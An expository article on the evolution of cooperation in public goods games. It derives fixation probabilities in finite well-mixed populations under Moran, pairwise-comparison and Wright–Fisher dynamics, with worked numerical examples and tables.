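# Fixation probabilities in public goods games: modelling the evolution of cooperation in finite, well-mixed populations

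## The public goods game and two ways to model its evolution

A public goods game models a common situation in which the members of a group can produce something that benefits all of them, but each member does best by letting the others contribute. Economists run the game with volunteers in the laboratory, and biologists apply it to yeast cells that break down sugar for their neighbours as well as themselves, and to animals that hunt together. Because individuals do better by free riding, cooperation in these settings needs an explanation. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how behaviours spread according to how much they benefit the individuals that adopt them, have spent decades looking for one.

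Researchers model how behaviours spread in a public goods game in two ways. The older method treats the population as infinitely large and tracks the share of each behaviour with a deterministic equation, so the same starting shares always lead to the same outcome. The other treats the population as finite and includes chance. Its central quantity is the fixation probability, the chance that a behaviour that starts in one individual spreads to the whole population.

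### The linear game

In the standard version each of the n members of a group decides whether to pay a fixed cost c into a common pool. The experimenter, or nature, multiplies the pool by a factor r greater than 1 and splits the result equally among all n members, whether they paid or not. A player who pays is a cooperator and a player who does not is a defector. If k members cooperate, the pool holds kc, grows to krc and yields krc/n per head. The payoffs are therefore

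$$\pi_D(k) = \frac{krc}{n}, \qquad \pi_C(k) = \frac{krc}{n} - c.$$

Take a group of five with r = 3 and c = 1. One player's earnings depend on how many of the other four contribute:

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings from defecting | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Earnings from cooperating | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Defecting earns 0.4 more than cooperating in every column. A contribution of 1 becomes 3 in the pool, but the contributor gets back only a fifth of that, 0.6, and the other 2.4 goes to the rest of the group. In general, a player who contributes c gets back rc/n, a net loss of c(1 − r/n) whenever r is below n. Defection is then the best choice whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. Yet in a group of five cooperators each player earns 2, while in a group of five defectors each earns nothing. For any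 r between 1 and n, players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if all had contributed.

The 0.4 is easy to confuse with the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators in the same group. That gap is always c, because both receive the same share of the pool and only the cooperators contributed. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains less than c, because the switch also shrinks the pool. If r exceeds n, switching lowers the player's own payoff, so contributing is the better choice, although defectors in the group still earn more than cooperators.

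The game is unusually simple because the gain from defecting is the same in every column. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) points out that, in an unstructured population, one round in a group of n is equivalent to n − 1 donation games, in each of which a cooperator pays a cost to give one partner a larger benefit. In the example, a cooperator gives 0.6 to each of four partners at a net cost of 0.1 per partner.

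Few real public goods are linear, and Hauert and McAvoy cite a finding that nobody has reported one outside behavioural experiments. Some goods yield nothing below a minimum number of contributors, and others bring rising or falling returns as more people contribute. When returns vary like this, defection need not be dominant, and cooperators and defectors can coexist. The linear game remains the usual starting point because it is the simplest case of the dilemma.

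### An infinite population

Classical game theory assumes that players reason their way to the best move. In the 1970s, John Maynard Smith and George Price dropped that assumption and let payoffs determine which strategies multiply. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes two interpretations of this idea, neither of which requires much thought from the players. In the genetic interpretation, individuals inherit their strategy, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, individuals imitate others who are doing better.

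For a very large population the standard tool is the replicator equation. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, $\pi_i$ the average payoff of that strategy and $\langle\pi\rangle$ the average payoff of the whole population, then

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left(\pi_i - \langle\pi\rangle\right).$$

A strategy's share grows when the strategy earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. The payoffs usually change as the shares change.

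Applying this to the linear game takes one further assumption, that the population is well-mixed: groups form at random, so everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the share of cooperators. A player then meets (n − 1)x cooperators on average among the n − 1 others in the group, whichever strategy that player uses. Cooperators and defectors thus draw the same income from their companions, and they differ only in the cost of their own contribution and the part of it that returns to them. The average payoff of cooperators is lower by c(1 − r/n), and the equation becomes

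$$\dot{x} = -\,x(1-x)\,c\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right).$$

When r is below n, the right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so the share of cooperators falls toward zero from any starting mix. In the example, the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about a third in each unit of time. A population with 99% cooperators has 99% defectors after about 23 units, and average earnings drop from 1.98 to 0.02. A population of only cooperators would stay that way, since the equation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody plays, but adding even a few defectors would start the decline. When r is above n, the right-hand side is positive and cooperators take over.

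### A finite population

Suppose now that the population has only ten members, one of them a cooperator, and that they play in random groups of five with the same payoffs as before. The cooperator is always grouped with four defectors and earns −0.4. Each defector shares a group with the cooperator with probability 4/9, so it earns about 0.27 on average. The population changes by a Moran process. At each step, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen individual. Fitness has to be positive, so let it be $e^{wu}$, where u is the average payoff and w, the selection intensity, sets how strongly payoffs affect reproduction.

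Starting from one cooperator with w = 0.1, the next change in the number of cooperators is a rise to two with probability 0.48 and a fall to zero with probability 0.52. Defectors have only a slight advantage, so cooperators can still increase substantially by chance. With w = 1, the probability of a rise is 0.34. The selection intensity w therefore affects the odds that cooperators increase in a finite population, whereas in the replicator equation it affects only the speed of change.

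Chance can also eliminate a strategy. Without mutation, a lost strategy cannot return because nobody is left to pass it on, so a population made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors stays that way. These two states are called absorbing. Luck can push the numbers either way from any mixture, so every population eventually reaches one of them. Theorists therefore study which strategy takes over, and how often, rather than which mixture the population will settle into.

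Such a takeover is called fixation. The fixation probability of cooperation, $\rho_C$, is the probability that a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors takes over the population. Likewise, $\rho_D$ is the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. Both can be calculated from the ratio between the probabilities that the number of cooperators rises and that it falls, taken at each possible number of cooperators. The formula has to be derived separately.

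A fixation probability is hard to interpret without a benchmark, since even a beneficial mutant can die out by chance in the first few steps. The neutral benchmark is the fixation probability of a mutant with the same fitness as everyone else. In a population of N individuals with equal fitness, lines of descent die out one after another until everyone descends from one of the original N. Each of them had the same chance of being that ancestor, so the neutral benchmark is 1/N, or 1% in a population of 100.

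Hauert and McAvoy call a strategy *advantageous* if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N, and *favoured* over another strategy if its fixation probability exceeds the other's. Suppose that in a population of 100 a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.02 and a single defector with probability 0.03. Both strategies are advantageous, since both probabilities exceed the neutral value of 0.01, but defection is favoured. When mutations are rare, the population plays the favoured strategy most of the time. Many biologists instead write that selection favours one strategy replacing another when they mean only that its fixation probability exceeds 1/N.

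### Stability when numbers are small

Traditionally, a strategy is called evolutionarily stable if, when everybody in an infinite population plays it, it earns more than any strategy that an infinitesimally small share of mutants might try. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) proposed a version for a population of N, with two conditions. Selection must oppose invasion, meaning that a single mutant has a lower fitness than the residents, and it must oppose replacement, meaning that the mutant's fixation probability is below 1/N.

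The second condition is needed because a mutant may do badly while it is rare and very well once it is common. Nowak and colleagues give the example of tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A lone tit-for-tat player among unconditional defectors loses a little in the first round of each game, so in an infinite population selection removes tit-for-tat if it is rare enough. But a few tit-for-tat players get high payoffs from one another. Nowak and colleagues worked out when a single tit-for-tat player is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant under weak selection, using a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator otherwise. The game must last on average more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, 6.75 in a population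 of four, and 3 in a large population.

Population size can even reverse the result. The same paper describes a game in which strategy B dominates strategy A, so B takes over an infinite population from any starting mix. With 17 or fewer individuals only A is stable in the new sense, with 18 to 21 both are, and from 22 upwards only B is. In a small population, harming a competitor gives an individual an advantage and helping one puts it at a disadvantage, because each competitor makes up a noticeable part of the rest of the population. Hauert and McAvoy work through an extreme case in the linear public goods game. If the group is the whole population, every defector earns c more than every cooperator whatever the value of r, so cooperators tend to decline even when r exceeds n and they would take over under the replicator equation.

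Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) found in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* that selection between two strategies can follow eight patterns in a finite population, compared with three generic patterns in an infinite one (one strategy wins, the two coexist, or the starting mix decides the winner). The finite-population patterns depend on whether selection favours or opposes invasion, and favours or opposes replacement, in each direction. This gives sixteen combinations, but only eight can occur in a Moran process with game payoffs, as Pires and Broom (2022) note in *More can be better*.

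For the linear game with r below n, both methods favor defection. A cooperator earns less on average than a defector in every mixture, so defection meets both conditions for stability at every population size. The finite model also gives the probability that a lone cooperator takes over, which happens occasionally but is impossible under the replicator equation. The two methods can disagree more sharply when returns vary with the number of contributors or players have more than two strategies.

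### Two lineages

The finite-population approach has two sources, whose vocabularies still differ. One is population genetics. Sewall Wright had modelled populations in which each generation replaces the last all at once. In 1958 the statistician Patrick Moran, in *Random processes in genetics*, let births and deaths happen one at a time, so that generations overlap. The number of carriers of a gene then changes by at most one per step, which makes exact solutions possible. In Moran's model, an individual's fitness did not depend on what others did. In 2004 Nowak and colleagues made it depend on the payoffs of a game. Pires and Broom date the study of evolutionary games in finite populations from that step, although Nowak and colleagues' paper cites earlier work, including a 1988 article on stable strategies in finite populations.

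The other source is economics, where the study of how play develops under continual small random shocks is called *stochastic adaptive dynamics*. Norman (2003), in *The Evolution of Conflict under Inertia*, traces the field to three papers. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, argued that evolutionary stability does not capture what lasts in the long run under random disturbance, and defined a "stochastically stable set" that does. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite number of players with recurring mutations in games with two equilibria, where a player who deviates alone from either one does worse. In large populations their process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one the population moves towards from the wider range of starting mixes. In Young (1993), *The Evolution of Conventions*,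 players choose their best reply to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, they typically keep to a single convention almost all the time.

According to Huhh's *The Role of Opportunistic Punishment in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2019), Young objected that the older theory treats shocks as isolated events. A stable state recovers from one small disturbance, but a steady stream of them can add up and tip the population into another state. Economists and biologists both take this risk seriously but measure it differently. The economists of 1993 compared equilibria by the number of mutations needed to dislodge them, whereas the biologists calculate the fixation probability of a single mutant. Huhh applies the biologists' method to public goods games with punishment, but calls it by the economists' name.

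## Setting up the model: payoffs and the rule for changing strategy

To calculate a fixation probability, a modeller must know how likely the number of cooperators is to rise or fall from each possible mixture of strategies. These probabilities depend on how the modeller assumes players form groups, which determines what each strategy earns, and on the update rule, which sets how players change strategy in response to those earnings.

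### Drawing groups from a finite population

Suppose that i of the N individuals cooperate and that groups of n form at random. A player's n − 1 companions come from the other N − 1 individuals, of whom i − 1 cooperate if the player is a cooperator and i if it is a defector. A cooperator meets slightly fewer cooperators on average than a defector does, because it cannot meet itself. With 50 cooperators in a population of 100 and groups of five, a cooperator has on average 1.98 cooperators among its four companions, and a defector has 2.02.

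Draws without replacement follow the hypergeometric distribution. If m of the N − 1 others cooperate, the probability of k cooperators among the companions is the number of ways to pick k cooperators and n − 1 − k defectors, divided by the number of ways to pick any n − 1 of the others:

$$h_m(k) = \frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{N-1-m}{n-1-k}}{\binom{N-1}{n-1}}.$$

Here m is i − 1 for a cooperator and i for a defector. Hauert and McAvoy average the payoffs in a single group over these probabilities:

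$$u_C(i) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} h_{i-1}(k)\,\pi_C(k+1), \qquad u_D(i) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} h_i(k)\,\pi_D(k).$$

The argument of $\pi_C$ is k + 1 because the cooperator itself also contributes. The appendix of Huhh gives a similar pair of formulas, but with n − k companions drawn from the second pool instead of the required n − 1 − k. The sums also apply to nonlinear returns.

In the linear game each contribution adds the same amount to everyone's share, so only the average number of cooperating companions matters. That average is (n − 1)(i − 1)/(N − 1) for a cooperator and (n − 1)i/(N − 1) for a defector. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, use this to reduce the sums to

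$$u_C(i) = \frac{rc}{n}\left(1 + \frac{(n-1)(i-1)}{N-1}\right) - c, \qquad u_D(i) = \frac{rc}{n}\,\frac{(n-1)\,i}{N-1}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels every term that contains i and leaves the payoff gap

$$\delta = u_C - u_D = c\left[\frac{r}{n}\,\frac{N-n}{N-1} - 1\right].$$

The payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. In the earlier example with N = 10, n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 0.67 less than defectors at every mixture.

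Tracking a single contribution gives the same result. The contributor pays c and gets back rc/n. The other n − 1 group members also receive rc/n each, which averages (rc/n)(n − 1)/(N − 1) over the N − 1 other individuals in the population. The gap δ is the contributor's net return minus this average. The average is negligible in a very large population, but in a small one it noticeably benefits the contributor's competitors.

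### How large r has to be

Cooperators earn more than defectors only if δ is positive, which requires

$$r > \frac{n(N-1)}{N-n}.$$

*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives the usual threshold for a well-mixed population, r = n, which is the limit of this expression for large N. For groups of five the finite population raises the threshold as follows:

| Population size N | 6 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
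|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r must exceed | 25 | 9 | 6.33 | 5.21 | 5.02 |

In a population of 100 with r between 5 and 5.21, a player who contributes raises its own payoff, but raises the average payoff of the others by more. At r = 5.1 and c = 1, the contributor gains 0.02, while the other 99 individuals gain an average of 0.041 each. Selection therefore favours defection, because withholding the contribution lowers the defector's payoff by less than it lowers the others' average payoff.

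Above the threshold cooperators do better on average, even though every defector still earns c more than the cooperators in the same group. Hauert and McAvoy identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses in the average over all groups. If four people, two of them cooperators, play in random pairs with r = 4 and c = 1, two cooperators who meet earn 3 each, two defectors earn nothing, and in a mixed pair the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 2. Each player meets the other player of the same type one time in three, so cooperators average 5/3 and defectors 4/3.

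This compensation disappears in the extreme case n = N, because no group then consists only of cooperators until everyone cooperates. The formula gives δ = −c. If ten people form a single group and r is 1,000, a contribution of 1 brings each of them 100, but only the contributor pays for it. Contributing is very profitable, yet selection works against it in every mixture of cooperators and defectors, so it can spread only by chance.

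The formulas assume that groups form at random from the whole population. Hauert and McAvoy also consider an arrangement in which every individual hosts one game and invites n − 1 others, so that each person plays n games on average. This multiplies the expected payoffs by n, which acts like stronger selection. A more consequential assumption is that players change strategy according to expected payoffs, even though the payoff from any single round depends on which co-players are drawn. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (2016) notes that this usually means people play many games between changes of strategy. It also describes an exception for two-player games. If two individuals each play once against the same third individual, and one then copies the other with a probability linear in the difference between their payoffs, the dynamics are the same as with expected payoffs.

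### From payoff to fitness

Because payoffs can be negative, modellers have to choose how to convert them into fitness. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) notes that the conversion can take any form in which fitness increases with payoff. Most of the literature uses one of two forms.

Linear fitness mixes a constant background of 1 with the payoff π:

$$f = 1 - w + w\pi.$$

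At w = 0 everyone has fitness 1 and strategies spread only by chance. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff. When the lowest possible payoff, π_min, is negative, w must stay below 1/(1 − π_min) to keep fitness positive. In the running example a lone cooperator earns −0.4, so w has to stay below 0.71. The limit is lower when players can fine one another. With the fines that Huhh uses, a defector grouped with four punishers earns −1.6, which puts the limit at 0.38, and Huhh sets w to 0.25. Some authors write linear fitness as 1 + wπ instead. An intensity of w in the first form gives the same dynamics as w/(1 − w) in the second, so 0.25 in one paper may be 0.33 in another.

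Exponential fitness is

$$f = e^{w\pi}.$$

The exponential fitness function exp(wπ) is positive for every payoff π, so w can take any value from zero upwards, and for small w it is nearly the same as 1 + wπ. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019) adopt it in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* for these reasons and because it simplifies the calculation of fixation probabilities by turning a product of fitness ratios into the exponential of a sum of payoff differences.

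Under linear fitness, a given payoff gap has less effect on relative fitness when everyone's payoff is higher. In the running example with N = 10 and w = 0.5, a defector's payoff is always 0.67 higher than a cooperator's, but the defector is 2.11 times as fit when there is one cooperator and only 1.24 times as fit when there are nine. Under exponential fitness the ratio is always 1.40, because adding the same bonus to every payoff multiplies all fitnesses by the same factor, which cancels. Exponential fitness therefore suits situations in which only the payoff difference between competitors matters. Linear fitness suits those in which the game adds to a fixed background of reproductive success, and it causes little distortion when selection is weak.

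### The Moran process

In the Moran process the number of cooperators rises by one if a cooperator reproduces and its copy replaces a defector, and it falls by one in the opposite case. If $F = i f_C + (N-i) f_D$ is the total fitness of the population, the probabilities are

$$T_i^+ = \frac{i f_C}{F}\cdot\frac{N-i}{N}, \qquad T_i^- = \frac{(N-i) f_D}{F}\cdot\frac{i}{N}.$$

In each formula the first fraction is the chance that the right type reproduces and the second is the chance that the copy replaces the other type. With the remaining probability the copy replaces one of its own kind and nothing changes. Dividing the two formulas cancels almost everything:

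$$\frac{T_i^-}{T_i^+} = \frac{f_D}{f_C} = e^{-w\delta}.$$

The last step uses exponential fitness. If defectors earn more, δ is negative and the ratio exceeds 1, so the number of cooperators is more likely to fall than to rise. In the linear game, δ is the same for every mix of cooperators and defectors, so the ratio is too, and the number of cooperators follows a random walk with a constant bias. When the group is the whole population, the ratio is $e^{wc}$, which doesn't depend on r. With w and c both equal to 1, the number of cooperators is about 2.7 times as likely to fall as to rise.

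### Pairwise comparison

The Moran process describes inheritance naturally. As a model of learning it is less convincing, since it implies that people choose whom to copy by weighing the success of everyone in the population. Under a pairwise comparison rule, a randomly chosen focal player looks at only one other player, the model, and decides whether to adopt that player's strategy. The common version uses the Fermi function from statistical physics. If the focal player expects $u_f$ and the model $u_m$, the focal player switches with probability

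$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w(u_m - u_f)}}.$$

A player copies another player with the same payoff half the time. The probability of copying rises toward 1 as the other player's payoff advantage grows, but players sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. As w becomes very large, the rule turns into strict imitation of the better performer, however small the difference in payoff.

The number of cooperators can change only if the focal player and the model have different strategies, which happens with probability i(N − i)/N² in each direction. The transition probabilities are therefore

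$$T_i^{+} = \frac{i}{N}\,\frac{N-i}{N}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\delta}}, \qquad T_i^{-} = \frac{i}{N}\,\frac{N-i}{N}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{w\delta}}.$$

Their ratio is $(1+e^{-w\delta})/(1+e^{w\delta})$, which simplifies to $e^{-w\delta}$, the same as in the Moran process with exponential fitness. For one cooperator in a population of ten, with w = 0.1 and the payoffs used so far, the two rules compare as follows:

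| In one step | Moran process | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators rise to two | 0.0847 | 0.0435 |
| Cooperators fall to zero | 0.0906 | 0.0465 |
| Nothing changes | 0.8247 | 0.9100 |
| Ratio of fall to rise | 1.07 | 1.07 |

A change takes about twice as many steps under pairwise comparison, but the odds that it goes one way rather than the other are the same under both rules. Fixation probabilities depend only on those odds, so they are also the same.

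Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014) proved in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* that this agreement is unusual. They asked which fitness functions and imitation rules give equal fixation probabilities in every game and at every selection intensity. If imitation depends only on the difference between two payoffs, equality requires the ratio of the two fitnesses to depend only on that difference too, and only exponential functions have this property. The Fermi function then follows if the probabilities of copying a player who is ahead by some amount and one who is behind by the same amount add up to 1. Linear fitness can be matched only by a rule that uses both payoffs separately, in which the focal player switches with probability $f_m/(f_f + f_m)$, the role model's share of their combined fitness.

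These distinctions matter when w is large, but under weak selection a broad class of rules gives similar results. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) mentions rules under which nobody ever copies a player who earns less. Under such rules, chance affects when the population changes but not in which direction, so a lone cooperator in the linear game with r below n can never take over. The small fixation probabilities that the Fermi rule gives to cooperators therefore come from the assumption that people sometimes copy players who earn less. Experiments are needed to find out whether, and how often, people do this.

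### The Wright–Fisher process

The Wright–Fisher process, the older model in which each generation replaces the last all at once, suits species whose generations do not overlap. Each of the N places in the next generation goes to a cooperator, independently of the others, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{i f_C}{i f_C + (N-i) f_D},$$

so the chance of moving from i cooperators to j follows the binomial distribution:

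$$P(i \to j) = \binom{N}{j} p_i^{\,j} (1-p_i)^{N-j}.$$

*On the Stochastic Evolution of Finite Populations* (Chalub and Souza, 2016) compares this process with the Moran process. The expected change in the number of cooperators is $Np_i - i$ per generation here and $p_i - i/N$ per step in the Moran process, so it is N times as large in one generation as in one Moran step. A generation also has a much wider range of outcomes than a Moran step. For the lone cooperator in the table, the next generation has no cooperators with probability 0.37 and two or more with probability 0.24.

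Because these jumps can skip intermediate mixtures, the ratios of downward to upward transition probabilities no longer determine the fixation probability, and a modeller has to compute it numerically, approximate it or bound it. Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues (2016), in *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model*, derived an upper and a lower bound for two-player games in which one strategy dominates. Both bounds have the form $(1-q^i)/(1-q^N)$, which is the exact fixation probability in a Moran process with a constant fitness ratio, but they use different values of q between 0 and 1.

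Chalub and Souza show that the chance of fixation always rises with the number of mutants in a Moran process, but can fall in a Wright–Fisher process if $p_i$ falls somewhere as $i$ increases. This never happens in two-player games under the usual definition of fitness, but they found examples with three players. Public goods games usually involve at least three players, but the linear game with exponential fitness has a constant payoff gap, so $p_i$, and therefore the chance of fixation, always rises with $i$.

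### What happens as the population grows

Let x = i/N be the share of cooperators, and count N steps of the Moran or pairwise comparison process as one unit of time. Traulsen and Hauert expand the equations of the finite process in powers of 1/N. The average movement of x is $T^+ - T^-$, and the variance that chance adds per unit of time is $(T^+ + T^-)/N$. The random part vanishes as N grows, which leaves

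$$\dot{x} = T^+(x) - T^-(x).$$

Simulations of a game with a dominant strategy started with 20% of players using it, and the population evolved by the Fermi rule with w = 1. The outcomes of different runs soon spread widely in a population of 100, but the spread was barely visible with 10,000 individuals.

Each update rule produces its own version of the deterministic equation. Here δ is the gap in an infinite population, −c(1 − r/n) for the linear game, and $\langle f\rangle$ is average fitness:

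| Rule | Change in x for large N | With weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison (Fermi) | $x(1-x)\tanh(w\delta/2)$ per unit of time | $\tfrac{w}{2}\,x(1-x)\,\delta$ |
| Moran process | $x(1-x)(f_C - f_D)/\langle f\rangle$ per unit of time | $w\,x(1-x)\,\delta$ |
| Wright–Fisher process | $x(1-x)(f_C - f_D)/\langle f\rangle$ per generation | $w\,x(1-x)\,\delta$ |

The entries in the right-hand column are the replicator equation at different speeds, with the Moran process twice as fast as pairwise comparison. Under stronger selection the trajectories diverge. With the Fermi rule the speed cannot exceed x(1 − x), however large the payoff gap, because each comparison changes at most one player's strategy. The Moran process divides the change by average fitness, so with linear fitness a population with a high average payoff evolves more slowly than one with a low average payoff, as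 seen earlier in the ratios of 2.11 and 1.24. All of these equations have the same rest points, and the same ones are stable under the Moran and Fermi rules.

The limit assumes that n and w stay fixed while N grows. If groups grow along with the population, the finite-size correction never disappears. When every group contains half the population, for example, r has to exceed roughly 2n whatever the population size. The selection intensity also matters, because the balance between selection and chance depends on wN. A population of 10,000 with w = 0.00001 still drifts almost at random. A population of 100 with w = 1 follows the deterministic path fairly closely once both strategies are common.

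Even in an arbitrarily large population, a single mutant with a better strategy can die out by chance. Under the replicator equation, a better strategy takes over from any positive share of the population, but one individual's share approaches zero as the population grows. Chumley and colleagues showed that, in the Wright–Fisher process, the probability that i individuals with a dominant strategy take over approaches $1 - q^i$ as the population size N grows, with q between 0 and 1, so the probability that a lone mutant fails approaches q.

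## Computing the fixation probability of one strategy against another

Let $\phi_i$ be the probability that cooperators eventually take over a population of N individuals, i of whom currently cooperate. Without mutation, a lost strategy cannot return, so $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_N = 1$. The fixation probability of a single cooperator, $\rho_C$, is $\phi_1$. The derivation below follows Traulsen and Hauert and holds for any process in which the number of cooperators changes by at most one per step. It therefore covers the Moran process and pairwise comparison but not the Wright–Fisher process.

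### Deriving the formula

In the next step the number of cooperators rises with probability $T_i^+$, falls with probability $T_i^-$, or stays the same. The chance of takeover from i is the average of the chances from these three outcomes:

$$\phi_i = T_i^+\phi_{i+1} + T_i^-\phi_{i-1} + (1 - T_i^+ - T_i^-)\,\phi_i.$$

Subtracting $\phi_i$ from both sides and collecting terms gives

$$T_i^+(\phi_{i+1} - \phi_i) = T_i^-(\phi_i - \phi_{i-1}).$$

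Let $d_i = \phi_i - \phi_{i-1}$ be the amount that the i-th cooperator adds to the chance of takeover, and let $\gamma_i = T_i^-/T_i^+$ be the probability of losing a cooperator divided by the probability of gaining one. The equation becomes $d_{i+1} = \gamma_i d_i$. If a loss is twice as likely as a gain, a gain must raise the chance of takeover by twice as much as a loss lowers it. Otherwise the average chance after the step would differ from the chance before it. The probability that nothing changes cancels, so the chance of takeover depends only on the ratios $\gamma_i$.

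The first difference is $d_1 = \phi_1 - \phi_0 = \phi_1$. Applying the rule repeatedly gives $d_2 = \gamma_1\phi_1$, then $d_3 = \gamma_1\gamma_2\phi_1$, and in general

$$d_{k+1} = \phi_1\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_j.$$

All N differences together add up to $\phi_N - \phi_0 = 1$, so

$$\rho_C = \phi_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma_1 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 + \dots + \gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}}.$$

Adding only the first i differences gives the chance of takeover from i cooperators:

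$$\phi_i = \rho_C\left(1 + \gamma_1 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 + \dots + \gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{i-1}\right).$$

If rises and falls are equally likely in every mixture, each product is 1, and the formulas reduce to 1/N and i/N.

The textbook chapter *Moran Process* works through a small case in which the ratios vary. Four students all cite a textbook until one of them starts citing a preprint, and each student's fitness is the total payoff from games with the other three. The ratio of a textbook citer's fitness to a preprint citer's is 2 when there is one preprint citer, 3/4 when there are two, and 0 when there are three. The running products are 2, 1.5 and 0, so the preprint takes over with probability 1/(1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0) = 2/9. This is slightly below the neutral 1/4 because the preprint's advantage when it has two or three citers does not quite make up for its disadvantage when it has one.

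### The ratio of the two fixation probabilities

A single defector among N − 1 cooperators takes over whenever the cooperators fail to, since every run ends in one of the two uniform populations. Its fixation probability is therefore $\rho_D = 1 - \phi_{N-1}$, which is the last difference, $d_N$. Since $\rho_C$ is the first difference, the rule for successive differences gives

$$\frac{\rho_D}{\rho_C} = \prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\gamma_i.$$

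In the reading group this product is 0, so a lone textbook citer among three preprint citers can never win the others back.

With exponential fitness or the Fermi rule, each ratio is $\gamma_i = e^{w(u_D(i) - u_C(i))}$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\rho_D}{\rho_C} = w\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left[u_D(i) - u_C(i)\right].$$

Defection is favoured if defectors have a higher average payoff than cooperators when all mixtures of the two are weighted equally. The selection intensity w multiplies the whole sum, so it can widen the difference between the two fixation probabilities but never reverse their order. In the linear game, the payoff gap δ is the same in every mixture, and w times the sum is $wc\,[(N-1) - r(N-n)/n]$.

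### Five individuals, by hand

Suppose that five individuals play in random groups of three, with r = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.5. The payoff gap is δ = (2/3)(2/4) − 1 = −2/3, so every ratio is $\gamma = e^{0.5 \times 2/3} = e^{1/3} \approx 1.396$.

| Number of cooperators, i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's average payoff | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Defector's average payoff | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
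| Product of the first i ratios | 1.396 | 1.948 | 2.718 | 3.794 |
| Chance that cooperators take over | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.400 | 0.651 |

One plus the four products is 10.86. A single cooperator therefore takes over with probability 1/10.86 ≈ 0.092, and a single defector with probability 3.794/10.86 ≈ 0.35, which agrees with 1 − 0.651. Under neutral drift, each probability would be 0.2. Even when three of the five individuals are cooperators, cooperation dies out 60% of the time, though a lone defector also dies out in about two cases out of three.

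Half of the cooperators' disadvantage comes from the population's small size. With the same r and n, the payoff gap in a very large population would be −1/3 instead of −2/3.

### A hundred individuals

Because γ is constant in the linear game, the sum in the formula is a geometric series, and

$$\rho_C = \frac{\gamma - 1}{\gamma^N - 1}, \qquad \rho_D = \frac{1 - \gamma^{-1}}{1 - \gamma^{-N}}.$$

For N = 100, n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, the gap is δ = (3/5)(95/99) − 1 = −0.424 and γ = $e^{0.0424}$ ≈ 1.0433. Then γ¹⁰⁰ ≈ 69.6, which gives $\rho_C$ ≈ 0.0433/68.6 ≈ 0.0006 and $\rho_D$ ≈ 0.042, so $\rho_D/\rho_C$ = $e^{4.2}$ ≈ 67. A 4% disadvantage in the odds of each change makes a lone cooperator about 16 times less likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

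Changing only the population size shows how quickly the disadvantage builds up:

| Population size N | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral benchmark | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Single cooperator takes over | 0.073 | 0.0006 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Single defector takes over | 0.133 | 0.042 | 0.039 |

Cooperators seem to have a fairly good chance of fixation in the population of ten, but a neutral mutant would have a better one. The defector's fixation probability levels off near $1 - e^{w\delta}$ as the population grows, because the main risk is that defectors die out in the first few steps, and a larger population does not reduce that risk.

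These results hold generally for the compulsory linear game, in which everyone must take part. Whenever δ is negative, γ exceeds 1. Every term after the first in the N-term denominator of $\rho_C$ is then greater than 1, so $\rho_C$ is below 1/N. The same argument with the roles exchanged puts $\rho_D$ above 1/N. Since δ is negative for every r below n, cooperators are still at a disadvantage in a finite population, but their defeat is only probable, whereas under the replicator equation it is certain.

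### Varying the selection intensity

In this game, the cooperators' fixation probability falls steadily as selection strengthens. With N = 100, it is 0.0080 at w = 0.01, 0.0006 at w = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ at w = 1. More generally, Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013) proved in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* that under exponential fitness the fixation probability either rises with w throughout, falls throughout, or rises to a single peak and then falls.

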